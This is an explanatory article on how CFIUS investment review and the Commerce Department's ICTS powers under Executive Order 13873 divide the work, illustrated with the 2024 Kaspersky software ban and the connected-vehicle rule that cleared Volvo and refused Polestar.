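# The Commerce Department's power to block foreign-adversary technology, and how it complements CFIUS

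## What CFIUS can review, and what the 2019 order added

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body, reviews foreign acquisitions of American businesses, along with some smaller foreign investments and property deals, for risks to national security. It cannot review ordinary sales of products, software or services. On May 15, 2019, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13873, which allows the Commerce Department to prohibit or set conditions on dealings in information and communications technology and services (ICTS) from companies tied to China, Russia and other "foreign adversaries".

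CFIUS might stop a foreign company from taking a stake in a US semiconductor firm, whereas Commerce could stop a US company from buying individual semiconductors from a supplier in an adversary's jurisdiction. The Congressional Research Service gives this example in *The Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) Rule and Review Process* (2023).

### The deals that CFIUS can review

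The Treasury secretary chairs CFIUS, which has nine members, including the secretaries of State, Defense and Commerce. The committee first operated under a series of executive orders. Congress wrote the review process into law in 1988 because of concern about Japanese purchases of defense-related firms. It established the committee itself in statute in 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates tried to buy commercial operations at six US ports. This history comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026).

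CFIUS's oldest power is to review any merger, acquisition or takeover that could give a foreign person control of a US business. Treasury defines control broadly. Under *§ 800.208 Control* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, it means direct or indirect power "whether or not exercised", and a dominant minority of the votes can be enough. Treasury gives seventeen hypothetical deals as examples, which CustomsMobile's *§ 800.301* reprints. A foreign buyer that takes all of a company's shares and keeps the American directors still gains control, because it could replace them. Buying half the voting shares also counts, even if the buyer signs a contract not to use its votes for ten years.

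The target also has to be a US business, and Treasury's examples show how fine that distinction can be. CFIUS has no jurisdiction if a foreign company buys only a piece of proprietary software from an American firm, but if the company also buys the customer lists, branding, trademarks and domain names, it has acquired a US business. Similarly, the control rules don't cover the purchase of an empty warehouse, but they do if the warehouse comes with its staff, customer list, equipment and inventory software.

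Until 2018, a foreign investor could avoid CFIUS review by not taking control of a US business. Congress changed that with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which became law on August 13, 2018. CFIUS kept its existing jurisdiction and gained the power to review minority stakes in what the regulations call TID US businesses, which deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The size of the stake matters less than the rights that come with it. Under Treasury's definition of a covered investment, reproduced on FindLaw, the investor must gain at least one of three things: access to important nonpublic technical information; a board seat, an observer's place or the right to nominate someone to either; or some other part in substantive decisions beyond voting its shares. A passive holding with none of these rights is not covered.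 Under Treasury's 2020 rule, available on GovInfo, CFIUS can also review a later change in rights that would turn an existing holding into a covered investment.

FIRRMA also extended CFIUS review to certain real estate deals that don't involve a business, such as purchases of land close to military installations or property within ports and airports. CFIUS's jurisdiction over these deals depends on lists of sites. In 2022 Treasury concluded that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over a Chinese firm's purchase of land near an Air Force base in North Dakota. Treasury has since added some bases to the list.

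Most filings are voluntary. Companies file anyway because a cleared deal is protected from renewed review, known as a safe harbor, while an unreported deal stays open to review indefinitely. In 2025 the committee received 140 short declarations and 207 full notices. It imposed or negotiated conditions in 25 of the notices, and in seven cases the parties dropped the deal because they could not agree with the committee on how to address its concerns. Only the president can block a deal outright. To do so, the president must find credible evidence that the foreign party might threaten national security and conclude that no other law provides adequate authority to address the threat. The Congressional Research Service counts 11 such blocks since 1990, two of which the government never enforced.

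One of those two shows how much CFIUS's power depends on a purchase. When Trump moved in 2020 to force TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to divest, the CFIUS case rested on ByteDance's earlier acquisition of Musical.ly, a video app. If ByteDance had won its American audience without buying a company, CFIUS would have had no deal to unwind.

### Building instead of buying

A company that starts a US business from scratch makes what investment lawyers call a greenfield investment. In one of Treasury's examples, a foreign company incorporates a new subsidiary, arranges financing, builds a plant, hires people and buys the technology it needs. This is not a control transaction because the company has not acquired an existing US business. CFIUS may still be able to review the site under the real estate rules, but that review concerns the land and what is near it, not the product the plant will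 make.

Trump's America First Investment Policy, a presidential memorandum of February 21, 2025, proposed to close this gap. It called for wider CFIUS authority over greenfield investment, as the law firm Taft explained in *Allies and Adversaries*, though it created no immediate legal obligations. The law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* still described the greenfield provision as a direction to consider expanding CFIUS's authority. In Congress, Senator Bernardo Moreno introduced a bill on April 9, 2025 that would make CFIUS review new projects from "foreign countries of concern" and require the parties to file a declaration. The bill went to the Senate banking committee that day, and congress.wiki's *PROTECT Act of 2025* (2025) records no later action.

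By late summer 2026, the policy had not changed the law on greenfield investment. In its August 28 update, the Congressional Research Service listed the same three kinds of deal that CFIUS can review as before, and reported a concern in Congress that Chinese investment in new operations may fall outside current authority. CFIUS's jurisdiction comes from statute, and a change as large as adding greenfield investment probably requires a new one.

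### What Executive Order 13873 prohibits

Trump signed the 2019 order nine months after FIRRMA, which had widened the review of investment but did not extend it to sales. To cover sales, he took a different legal route, which starts with declaring a national emergency. He based the declaration on findings that foreign adversaries were exploiting vulnerabilities in ICTS for espionage and other malicious acts, and that unrestricted purchase or use of their technology made this easier, with potentially catastrophic effects (Federal Register, 2019). Presidents have renewed the emergency since, and the most recent notice attached to the order dates from May 11, 2026.

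Declaring a national emergency lets the president use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) to investigate, regulate or prohibit many dealings in property, including its acquisition, use, transfer and importation. The person or property must be under US jurisdiction, and a foreign country or national must have "any interest" in the property. Under Trump's order, even an interest in a contract to provide the technology is enough, so the power can cover a shop's order for a crate of modems. Trump delegated the IEEPA powers needed to carry out the order to the secretary of commerce. The Commerce power therefore has no statute of its own and depends on how courts read IEEPA.

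The order is a prohibition with a trigger. Nothing is illegal under it until the secretary, in consultation with a list of other agencies, has made two findings. The first concerns where the technology comes from: its designer, developer, manufacturer or supplier must be a person or company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct, or that falls under the adversary's jurisdiction. The other concerns danger, and any one of three risks will do:

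- an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of ICTS in the United States, at any point from design to maintenance;
- an undue risk of catastrophic effects on US critical infrastructure or the digital economy;
- some other unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of US persons.

Commerce's regulations group these under "undue or unacceptable risk". The third is a catch-all that seems to cover any serious security concern.

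Instead of banning a transaction, the commerce secretary can design or negotiate measures that reduce its risk and make them a condition of approval. The 2019 order covers whole classes of transactions as well as single ones, and an existing contract or license does not exempt a transaction.

### How far the definitions stretch

Much of the power's breadth comes from the term "ICTS transaction". The eCFR's *§ 791.2 Definitions* defines it as any acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in or use of ICTS, including continuing activities such as managed services, repairs and software updates. "Dealing in" includes selling, reselling and licensing. "Importation" includes bringing technology into the country by electronic transmission, such as by download.

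Businesses commenting on an earlier version of the rules called the definitions vague and overly broad, and warned that companies might avoid harmless deals for fear that Commerce would later undo them. Some asked Commerce to adopt a narrower meaning of "dealing in" from securities law, tied to a financial transaction. Commerce refused in its December 2024 final rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, published in the Federal Register. It explained that a test based on payment would miss risky technology that is provided free, such as antivirus services. Commerce also declined to define "use", to avoid excluding uses or misuses that turn out to be dangerous.

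The definition of a link to a foreign adversary is similarly broad. A company qualifies if it has its headquarters or principal place of business in an adversary country, or if it is organized under that country's laws. A company organized anywhere else, including in the United States, qualifies if a person or company with adversary ties has the power to decide important matters in it, whether through shares, board seats, contracts or informal arrangements. US companies worried that the definition would cover their own subsidiaries in China, and Commerce conceded that it could, since Chinese law might bind those subsidiaries. Commerce narrowed the definition for individuals, so US citizens and permanent residents do not qualify merely because they hold a second nationality or live in an adversary country. A company will not come under review solely for employing an adversary's nationals.

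Commerce generally answered the complaint about breadth by pointing out that it can act against a transaction only if the transaction also poses an undue or unacceptable risk. But Commerce itself judges whether that risk exists. The test limits how often the department will use the power, but it does little to help a company predict which of its suppliers are safe.

### Who counts as a foreign adversary

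Trump named no countries in the order. He left that to the secretary, whose list in the eCFR's *§ 791.4 Determination of foreign adversaries* had six entries as of August 7, 2026:

- China, including Hong Kong and Macau
- Cuba
- Iran
- North Korea
- Russia
- the "Maduro Regime", meaning the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro

The last substantive change to the list was the addition of Macau in the December 2024 rule. By August 2026 the Venezuelan entry was out of date. US forces had seized Maduro on January 3, and the government had taken him to New York for trial, according to the National Law Review. The entry names Maduro and his regime rather than Venezuela, so it is unclear what it now covers.

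Treasury has adjusted faster than Commerce. It keeps a separate country list for its controls on American investment abroad, and on October 22, 2026, it proposed rules that would leave Venezuela off that list, according to *US Treasury drops Venezuela from countries facing outbound US investment restrictions* (Andrea Shalal, Reuters, 2026). The proposal doesn't affect the Commerce list, which is used only for the 2019 order and its rules. Commerce could make the same change quickly, because revisions to its list take effect on publication, without prior notice or a comment period.

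### One router maker, five moves

To see how CFIUS and the Commerce Department divide the work, suppose a Chinese company that makes home routers wants to grow in the United States.

Suppose a Chinese company buys an American rival. This is the standard CFIUS case, in which a foreign person gains control of a US business. The committee can impose conditions or refer the deal to the president, who can block it. Commerce stays out of transactions that CFIUS is reviewing or has reviewed. But the purchase would make the rival an adversary-controlled company under Commerce's definition, even if its products kept their brand name.

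Now suppose the router maker takes a 10% stake, with a board seat, in a US firm that develops critical technology. Before FIRRMA, CFIUS could have reviewed the stake only if it gave the router maker control. Today the board seat is enough for CFIUS to review it. Commerce would have little basis to act, since a share in a company is not hardware, software or a data service. If the router maker gave up the seat, and had no access to technical information and no part in decisions, CFIUS could no longer review the investment.

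If the company only exports routers to American shops, CFIUS has nothing to review, because nobody has acquired any part of a US business. Commerce can act, because the shipment is an importation, the shops deal in ICTS when they resell the routers, and the maker's Chinese headquarters links it to an adversary. Home routers were also among the technologies Commerce could review when the Congressional Research Service described the process in 2023. Commerce would still have to find an undue or unacceptable risk, and the sales would be lawful until it did. The company has no duty to notify anyone before selling.

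If the router maker opens a US subsidiary by incorporating a company in Texas, hiring staff and building a plant, it has made a greenfield investment. CFIUS can act only if the site falls under the real estate rules or if the company buys an existing business along the way. Commerce cannot block the founding of the subsidiary, because setting up a company is not a dealing in ICTS, but it can act against what the subsidiary sells. The Texas company is adversary-controlled regardless of where it is organized, so Commerce can prohibit routers it makes in Texas and sells in Ohio just as it can prohibit routers from Shenzhen. A subsidiary that only did research and sold nothing would seem to fall outside most of CFIUS's and Commerce's authority.

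Commerce could also block software updates to routers already in people's homes, even those bought in 2018, before the order existed. For Commerce, each update is a new ICTS transaction, and also an importation if it comes from a server in China. CFIUS has no role, since an update involves no investment. Blocking updates would be a hard choice, because they also carry security patches, but Commerce made a similar one in 2024, when it barred the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from updating software already on American computers.

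## How Commerce reviews a supplier, and the Kaspersky ban of 2024

Trump's order left Commerce to write its own procedure, which the department published in the Federal Register on January 19, 2021, as an interim final rule, meaning one an agency can issue while it is still collecting comments. The final version followed in December 2024 and took effect on February 4, 2025. The procedure is now in Part 791 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Since March 2022, the program has been run by the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (the ICTS office), part of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. Kaspersky's case, the first to reach a decision, was handled under the 2021 rule, but any new case follows the steps and time limits of the 2024 rule.

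### How a case starts

A Commerce review begins when the secretary decides to open one, whereas most CFIUS cases begin when the companies notify the committee. A supplier cannot ask Commerce for clearance in advance. The information that prompts a review can come from the department's own work, a private company, or a referral from another federal agency.

Businesses worried that firms would use tips to get competitors investigated, and some wanted informants to swear that their information was true. Commerce still allowed private tips, but promised to vet them and to give the supplier the facts behind any proposed decision. It also pointed out that false statements to the department carry penalties.

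Once a review is open, Commerce can require any person to produce documents and answer questions under oath, with a subpoena if necessary. It must then decide whether it can review the transaction. The transaction must meet IEEPA's tests of US jurisdiction and foreign interest, be dated on or after January 19, 2021, and involve a listed type of technology. The list includes networking equipment, cameras, drones, internet-connected apps and data hosting that involves Americans' sensitive personal data. It also covers technology integral to any of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, from dams to financial services, or to any of 11 emerging fields, such as semiconductors, artificial intelligence and biotechnology.

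Commerce then considers the two findings in the 2019 order, a link to a foreign adversary and an undue or unacceptable risk. In judging risk, the secretary may consider the product's technical capabilities and market share, the adversary's degree of control over the supplier, the kind of customers the supplier has, and the severity and likelihood of harm. The secretary may also consider whether anything short of a ban would reduce the risk. Commerce set no formula for combining these factors and no minimum likelihood of harm.

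### From assessment to final determination

If the secretary thinks a transaction meets all the tests, Commerce sends its assessment to the other agencies named in the order, including Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security. They have 21 days to comment in writing. If an agency doesn't respond in that time, Commerce can assume it has no comment. The secretary can go ahead even if an agency disagrees.

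The next step is an initial determination, a written proposal either to prohibit the transaction or to allow it on conditions. Commerce must give the agencies at least 21 days' notice before serving it on the company. The document must explain its factual basis, but it cannot contain or refer to classified information, even when the decision relies on it, so a supplier may have to respond without seeing all the evidence. If the supplier sells to large numbers of consumers, Commerce can serve only the supplier, though it may also publish a notice.

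The company has 30 days to reply, and the secretary can add up to 30 more for good cause. A reply longer than 50 pages needs special permission. The company can dispute the facts, argue that circumstances have changed, or propose measures to reduce the risk. If no reply arrives within 30 days, the secretary can issue a final determination without consulting the other agencies again.

When a company does reply, Commerce must seek the agencies' agreement to the final determination, not just their comments. An agency has 14 days to object, through its deputy secretary or an official of at least equal rank, and if it doesn't, Commerce can presume that it agrees.

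Commerce must issue its final determination within 180 days of serving the initial one, unless the secretary decides in writing to take longer. Under the 2021 rule, the 180 days ran from the start of the review. Commerce changed this because companies could not tell when a review had begun. That is a fair reason, but the investigation before the initial determination now has no deadline.

The secretary can permit the transaction, prohibit it or allow it on agreed conditions, and must publish a notice of any prohibition. Commerce offers no administrative appeal, although it can amend or revoke its decisions at any time. A favorable decision is weaker than a CFIUS clearance because Commerce can still review related transactions later. The 2021 rule mentioned the "least restrictive means" of dealing with a risk. In 2024, after a commenter pointed out that this wording was ambiguous, Commerce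 replaced it with whatever means the secretary considers necessary.

A violation can bring a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The supplier, its customers and outsiders who knowingly help someone break a ban can all face these penalties. The secretary can depart from the full procedure if following it would probably cause extraordinary harm to national security.

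### The end of the one-million thresholds

Under the 2021 rule, Commerce could review home routers, webcams and drones only if they had sold at least a million units, and internet software only if it had more than a million users. It could review data services only if they handled the sensitive personal data of more than a million Americans. The 2024 rule removed these thresholds.

Commerce explained in the Federal Register that the numerical thresholds had been a poor measure of risk. A service that holds data on a few people with access to restricted government information could be more dangerous than one with millions of ordinary users. A hostile supplier could also keep its sales just below a threshold to avoid review. The secretary can still consider the number of users when judging how serious a risk is.

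This is a good argument about risk, but the thresholds also gave small suppliers and their customers some certainty. A company that had sold 50,000 webcams used to know that the webcam category did not cover it. Commerce replied that it did not expect to review more transactions without the thresholds, and that US companies might now feel less pressure to track the sales of suppliers they suspected of adversary ties.

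### What a CFIUS clearance protects

A single deal can fall under both systems. If a Chinese company buys an American data-hosting business, CFIUS can review the takeover, and Commerce might regard the same purchase as an acquisition of ICTS. Under section 791.3(b)(2), Commerce will not continue its review if CFIUS is examining that specific transaction as a covered transaction, meaning one within its legal power, or has concluded action on it.

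Some businesses wanted the exception to extend to every transaction by a company under a CFIUS mitigation agreement, in which the parties accept conditions in return for clearance. Commerce refused, arguing that safe harbor for an investment should not protect what the company sells afterward. Otherwise, a foreign buyer could get its investment cleared and then use the US company for malicious dealings in technology that CFIUS had never examined.

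Suppose CFIUS lets a Chinese investor buy an American maker of security cameras on condition that customer records stay in the United States. Commerce can later review the sale of those cameras to a power company, or a software update that engineers in Shenzhen write for them, but it cannot reopen the purchase. The camera maker may therefore have to satisfy two groups of officials about closely related risks. This burden should be smaller than it looks, since Commerce sits on CFIUS and must consult Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, in its own reviews.

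### The case against Kaspersky

The federal government had stopped using Kaspersky's antivirus software years before Commerce acted. The Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies to remove it in 2017, and Congress banned federal use in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018. The company sued on constitutional grounds and lost on May 30, 2018. Kaspersky (2018) complained that the government had acted without evidence of wrongdoing, and promised to appeal. The bans covered only the government's own computers, so households, hospitals and power companies could still buy the software.

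On August 25, 2021, the Justice Department asked Commerce to review Kaspersky's sales to everyone else in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) describes what followed. Commerce sent the company a subpoena in May 2022 and met with it in July and September. On October 5, 2023, Commerce served the initial determination, which proposed a ban. Kaspersky briefed officials in December and filed its written reply on January 3, 2024, 90 days after being served, whereas the 2024 rule would have allowed at most 60. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo signed the final determination on June 14, 2024, nearly three years after the referral and 253 days after the initial determination.

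CFIUS had no investment to review, because Commerce was examining software sales and Kaspersky already owned its US arm, a Massachusetts corporation. A Swiss subsidiary also sold licenses to Americans through Kaspersky's website, but those sales gave Kaspersky no stake in any US business. CFIUS could have reviewed a bid by Kaspersky for an American software firm, but blocking the bid would not have removed Kaspersky's antivirus from American computers.

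The link to a foreign adversary was easy to establish. A Russian company held the rights to the software, and the founder and majority owner, Eugene Kaspersky, lived in Russia. The company did not dispute that it was under Russian jurisdiction or that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service.

Commerce based its case on risk on the capabilities antivirus software needs. The software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, with access to everything on the machine. Commerce found that Russia could exploit this access to read files or install malicious software. Kaspersky could also hold back updates from chosen customers, leaving them open to attack. Its cloud service, the Kaspersky Security Network, collected suspicious files from users' computers for analysis, and Kaspersky could change daily what the software looked for. Other companies built Kaspersky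 code into their own products, sometimes without naming Kaspersky, so some customers might not have known they were running it.

Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia could see only data that did not identify individuals, and that it had safeguards against malicious code. Commerce answered that the company's leaders could change its internal policies at will, and that its engineers could get around those policies by writing weaknesses into the software. The standard license also allowed Kaspersky to collect device identifiers and location data, which could reveal who a user was.

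Kaspersky could also help Russian hackers break into computers without installing malicious code, by passing them information. Its scanning around the world gave it early knowledge of flaws in other companies' software and a list of machines running that software.

### The mitigation offer and Kaspersky's reply

Kaspersky offered to change its US operations and staffing and to add technical and operational controls. Commerce rejected the staffing changes because employees abroad, including in Russia, would still have access to the systems. It found that the technical controls did not address weaknesses introduced during software design, which mostly took place outside the United States, or the deliberate withholding of updates. Commerce concluded that none of the measures would be completely effective. A company with its engineers in Russia probably could not have met that standard without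 cutting its American business off from them.

In its reply to the announcement, Kaspersky (2024) said it had proposed letting a trusted third party verify the security of its products. It accused Commerce of acting on "the present geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns" instead of a comprehensive evaluation of the products. Outsiders cannot fully judge this dispute, because Commerce answered the company's proposals in detail in an appendix kept confidential to protect business information. But independent testing would have had limits, because a tester can examine only the current code, and Commerce was worried about what Russia might order the company to add to or leave out of a later update.

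In one sense, Kaspersky was right that the concerns were theoretical. The public findings in the determination cover what Russia could make the company do and describe no case in which someone had used its antivirus software against an American customer. Commerce did not need such a case because the order's test is risk. Commerce made a more direct accusation under a separate power. It put two Russian Kaspersky companies and a British one on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, for cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). Eugene Kaspersky denied any cooperation with Russian intelligence, WTTL's *Commerce Adds Kaspersky to Blacklist* reported. Treasury sanctioned twelve of the company's executives and senior leaders but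 not the company or its chief executive.

### Two cut-off dates, and what happened to customers

From July 20, 2024, Commerce barred Kaspersky from making new agreements with US persons for the banned products. Kaspersky could keep updating existing customers' software and running the Kaspersky Security Network for them until September 29. Resale, licensing for resale and the use of Kaspersky code in other companies' products also had to stop on that date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. Prohibition* explains that Commerce allowed the extra ten weeks so that customers could find a replacement. Training, threat intelligence and purely informational consulting stayed legal.

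The ban covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies wherever they were, including the companies' foreign branches, according to the Commerce guidance quoted in Campus Technology's *Federal Ban of Kaspersky Sales Cites 'Unacceptable' Security Risk* (2024). People who already had the software could keep using it without penalty, but after September 29 it would no longer receive the updates it needed to recognize new viruses.

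Kaspersky had said it would pursue all available legal options to keep its business. Within a month it announced that it would leave the country because opportunities there were "no longer viable", Silicon Republic reported. It began winding down on July 20, according to Fortune's *Kaspersky shutters US operations after government software ban* (2024). ITPro's *Kaspersky to shut down US division ahead of sales ban* put the job losses at fewer than 50. The 2018 court defeat would have helped only a little in predicting the outcome of a legal challenge, since it concerned the government's power to refuse software for its own systems, not its power to stop private customers from buying it.

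About a million US customers were moved to UltraAV, an antivirus product from the US-based Pango Group. Kaspersky's software installed UltraAV automatically and then deleted itself, according to SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines*. Some owners were alarmed to find a program they had not downloaded. According to Pango's account in Point Wild's *Statement on Kaspersky U.S. Customers Transition to UltraAV* (2024), Kaspersky began notifying customers on September 5 and emailed everyone with a valid address, and the automatic switch was meant to keep people from going unprotected. The switch also harmlessly demonstrated the access that had worried Commerce, although other antivirus companies could probably do the same.

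### The complaint that the power is too vague

Businesses feared that Commerce's vague definitions would discourage harmless trade, and the department's own estimates give that fear some support. It calculated that the rule could affect from 268,000 to about 4.5 million firms, at a yearly cost of $238 million to $20.3 billion.

In 2024 Commerce also told these businesses that each of its reviews under the 2021 rule had covered all the technology from one supplier, not an individual sale, because the supplier was the source of the risk. It added that it had never delayed a transaction during an investigation. This is reassuring for a business that buys a few routers, since Commerce is unlikely to open a case about that purchase.

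Commerce has so far focused on suppliers, but the 2024 rule still includes a procedure for reviewing a single sale between two identified parties. Focusing on suppliers does not help a business predict which one will be next, and when Commerce bans one, all of the supplier's American customers have to replace it at about the same time.

Companies had suggested several ways to reduce the uncertainty, including licenses, advance clearance, advisory opinions and a public list of restricted suppliers. Commerce adopted none of them in the 2024 rule, though it was still considering licenses. It also declined to give examples of the transactions it had in mind, because it thought each case too distinctive to describe in general terms. It expected businesses to learn from published final determinations. The first, on Kaspersky, had come out six months earlier. Companies can learn from it that deep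 access to a customer's machine counts heavily when the supplier's home government can compel its help, but they can learn much less about products with shallower access, such as a Chinese-made printer.

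## The connected-vehicle rule, from 2024 to its first refusals

In January 2025, Commerce completed a class rule for connected cars, a regulation that restricts a whole category of ICTS transactions at once, without first investigating a particular supplier. The rule bars certain Chinese and Russian software and communications hardware from new passenger cars. It also bars carmakers with strong enough links to China or Russia from selling connected cars in the United States, whoever supplied the parts, unless Commerce gives them permission.

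### Why Commerce regulated a whole class

Commerce had no single target in the car industry comparable to Kaspersky, a company whose product was already on American computers. China made nearly 33% of the world's passenger cars in 2023, according to the final rule in the Federal Register, and carmakers elsewhere were increasingly using Chinese technology. Some Chinese companies had announced plans for factories in Mexico, which could have given their cars favorable trade terms in the United States. Commerce wanted to act before Chinese technology spread further through the American market. Reviewing suppliers one by one would probably have been too slow, since the Kaspersky case took nearly three years.

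The threat Commerce described begins with the telematics control unit, the part that connects a car to the outside world. It gathers data such as location and speed from the car's sensors, and in some cars from cameras and microphones, and sends it out by radio. Commerce feared that China or Russia could use a supplier's access to copy this data or interfere with steering, braking or ignition. If many cars failed at once, they could block major roads. Data from police or military vehicles could show an adversary how quickly emergency services respond and what procedures they follow.

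Commerce had good evidence that such attacks are technically possible. It cited security researchers who broke into one carmaker's connectivity system, accessed private user data and unlocked functions including acceleration. It also pointed to Chinese laws that compel companies to help the security services and to report software flaws to the authorities before fixing them. Its examples of hacking by hostile states came from outside the car industry. In the SolarWinds operation, discovered in 2020, Russian intelligence used a software update to reach more than 18,000 users. Commerce acknowledged that many of the risks from cars were "forward-looking".

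The case for including Russia was weaker. Russia's car market had crashed in 2022, and Commerce relied mainly on Russian plans to rebuild the industry and on the country's record of hacking.

### What the rule covers

Commerce first considered six systems, including driver assistance and battery management. Businesses complained that this was too broad, and it narrowed the list to two:

- the vehicle connectivity system (VCS), which lets a car communicate by radio at frequencies above 450 megahertz, including cellular, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite links;
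- the automated driving system, which can do all of the driving for a sustained period. Features that only help a driver with steering or braking do not count.

The rule restricts both hardware and software for connectivity, but only software for automated driving. eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) includes modems, telematics units, Bluetooth modules and external antennas among the restricted hardware, but excludes simple parts such as brackets and diodes. The restricted software does not include firmware (the code that directly controls a single device) or most open-source code. Commerce also exempted software components that existed before March 17, 2026, as long as no company tied to a foreign adversary maintains or changes them afterward. A carmaker can therefore keep some old Chinese code if it moves the maintenance to a company without such ties.

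A connected vehicle is any road vehicle that has a wireless link to other networks or devices and a weight rating of 10,000 pounds or less. That covers nearly every new passenger car. Commerce left out heavier trucks and buses, and said it intended to propose a separate rule for commercial vehicles.

The software restrictions apply from model year 2027. The ban on importing Chinese or Russian connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030, or on January 1, 2029 for parts not tied to a model year. Importers can still bring in parts to repair older cars. The ban on sales by carmakers under Chinese or Russian control applies from model year 2027, even if all their hardware and software comes from elsewhere.

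### Declarations and authorizations

A carmaker must send Commerce a Declaration of Conformity at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. The declaration certifies that the restricted software did not come from a Chinese or Russian source and that the company has checked its supply chain. Hardware importers will have to do the same. A short confirmation is enough a year later if nothing important has changed. The bans apply only to companies that act "knowingly", which includes ignoring a high probability that a part is Chinese.

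One of the two ways Commerce can make exceptions is a general authorization, which permits a type of low-risk transaction without an application. Commerce's draft rule included examples, such as companies that make fewer than 1,000 vehicles and cars that spend fewer than 30 days a year on public roads, but the final rule left the details to later notices. Companies under Chinese or Russian control cannot use general authorizations.

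A company can apply for a specific authorization, which permits it to do something the rule would otherwise forbid. Commerce weighs the risk of data theft and remote control against the safeguards the applicant proposes, such as limits on the Chinese government's access. It has 90 days to decide but can extend that deadline. An authorization normally lasts at least one model year, and Commerce can change or withdraw it at any time. A company that is refused has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the bureau that made the decision.

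Companies can also ask for an advisory opinion on a planned transaction. Commerce had declined to offer such opinions in its general ICTS procedure a month earlier, so a carmaker has more certainty than a software company. But Commerce does not publish applications for specific authorizations or its decisions on them, so carmakers learn about each other's cases only from company announcements and the press.

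### A Chinese carmaker's plant in Ohio

Suppose a Chinese carmaker builds a new factory in Ohio and fits its cars with American modems and software. CFIUS would usually have no authority over the factory because it is a greenfield investment. Commerce could not stop the construction either, but section 791.304 of the rule would bar the company from selling the cars in the United States. The rule's definition of a connected vehicle manufacturer includes a company that assembles cars in the country for sale there.

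Commerce wrote the rule this way because it considers a Chinese-controlled carmaker a separate risk, even if the company is located in the United States and buys its technology from other suppliers. It explained in the Federal Register that a carmaker has direct access to every system in its cars and faces little outside oversight before it sells them.

Under the rule, the company could still build cars in Ohio for export or make trucks that weigh more than 10,000 pounds. It could also apply for a specific authorization, and the decision might depend on who is in office. Trump has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in America, according to Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*.

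### Volvo, Polestar and two harder cases

The Chinese group Geely controls two Swedish carmakers, Volvo Cars and Polestar, and both needed a specific authorization to keep selling in the United States. Volvo announced on May 26, 2026 that it had received one. Volvo said it had to apply "given our ownership" (Reuters, *Volvo Cars wins US approval to keep importing vehicles*). It had discussed its governance, technology and data security with the ICTS office and other officials (Jha, 2026, *Volvo Cars secures US nod to sell connected vehicles*). Its shares rose by as much as 9.6% the next morning (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Volvo Car Avoids US Ban on Connected Vehicles Tied to China*).

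Polestar announced a month later, on June 25, that Commerce had refused its application. The refusal bars it from selling cars in the United States from model year 2027 onward, according to CollisionWeek's *Polestar Refocuses on Europe After U.S. Denies Connected Vehicle Rule Authorization* (2026). The Polestar 3 is built at Volvo's plant in South Carolina, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US* (2026). Commerce has therefore already blocked sales of an American-made car because of who controls the brand. The case resembles the Ohio example, except that Polestar was using Volvo's plant and had not built its own.

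Polestar will not appeal, according to S&P Global's *US bans Polestar from selling vehicles amid tightening of China-linked connected-vehicle rules*. It had little to lose by leaving the US market. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Polestar to be banned from US market under Connected Vehicle Rule* noted that the United States accounted for only 6% of its retail sales in the first quarter of 2026, while Europe takes more than three-quarters of its deliveries.

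Commerce has not explained why it treated the two companies differently. Automotive Fleet suggested two possible reasons, that Volvo has a larger American business and that Polestar has closer ties to Geely, with which it shares vehicle platforms and software. The reason matters to other carmakers because, if the shared software was decisive, a company could improve its chances by separating its technology from its Chinese owner's. If Commerce gave weight to Volvo's American business, it was considering economic cost as well as security risk. The two results show that Chinese majority ownership doesn't by itself determine the outcome of an application.

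The rule can also affect companies with weaker Chinese links. Ford has made a request to Commerce about the Lincoln Nautilus, which it sells in the United States but builds in China. A factory in China is under Chinese jurisdiction, so software or hardware that it makes or supplies for the car could fall under the ban, although the rule does not ban Chinese assembly itself.

The Italian tire maker Pirelli has a Chinese shareholder, which could be a problem under the connected-vehicle rule for its tires that contain wireless electronics. The rule sets no ownership percentage at which a company counts as Chinese-controlled, so whether Pirelli does depends on how much power the shareholder has over its important decisions.

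### Objections to the rule

One commenter called the threats hypothetical and argued that Chinese and Russian companies have good reason not to exploit cars, since doing so could start a conflict. Commerce agreed that an attack could cause a conflict nobody wanted, but replied that the strategic benefit might still outweigh that risk. Commerce's reply seems right for a crisis when the countries are already close to war. It is less convincing for peacetime, when secretly collecting data would be a more likely use of the same access.

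Suppliers and carmakers were more concerned about the practical burden. They said the rule was too broad and the timetable too short, and that the declarations would force them to reveal trade secrets. Commerce partly relented, dropping a draft requirement that companies submit full lists of their hardware and software components. The final rule lets them hold supporting documents and submit them only if Commerce asks.

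Others thought the rule was too narrow. Several commenters wanted it to cover lidar, the laser sensors that help some cars detect their surroundings, because foreign adversaries supply much of it. Commerce accepted that Chinese lidar posed a risk but left it out, partly because the sensors rarely have their own connection to the outside world and partly to avoid disrupting supply chains. Another commenter complained that the rule did not address data carmakers had already sent to China. Commerce answered that applying the rule retroactively would not undo the harm.

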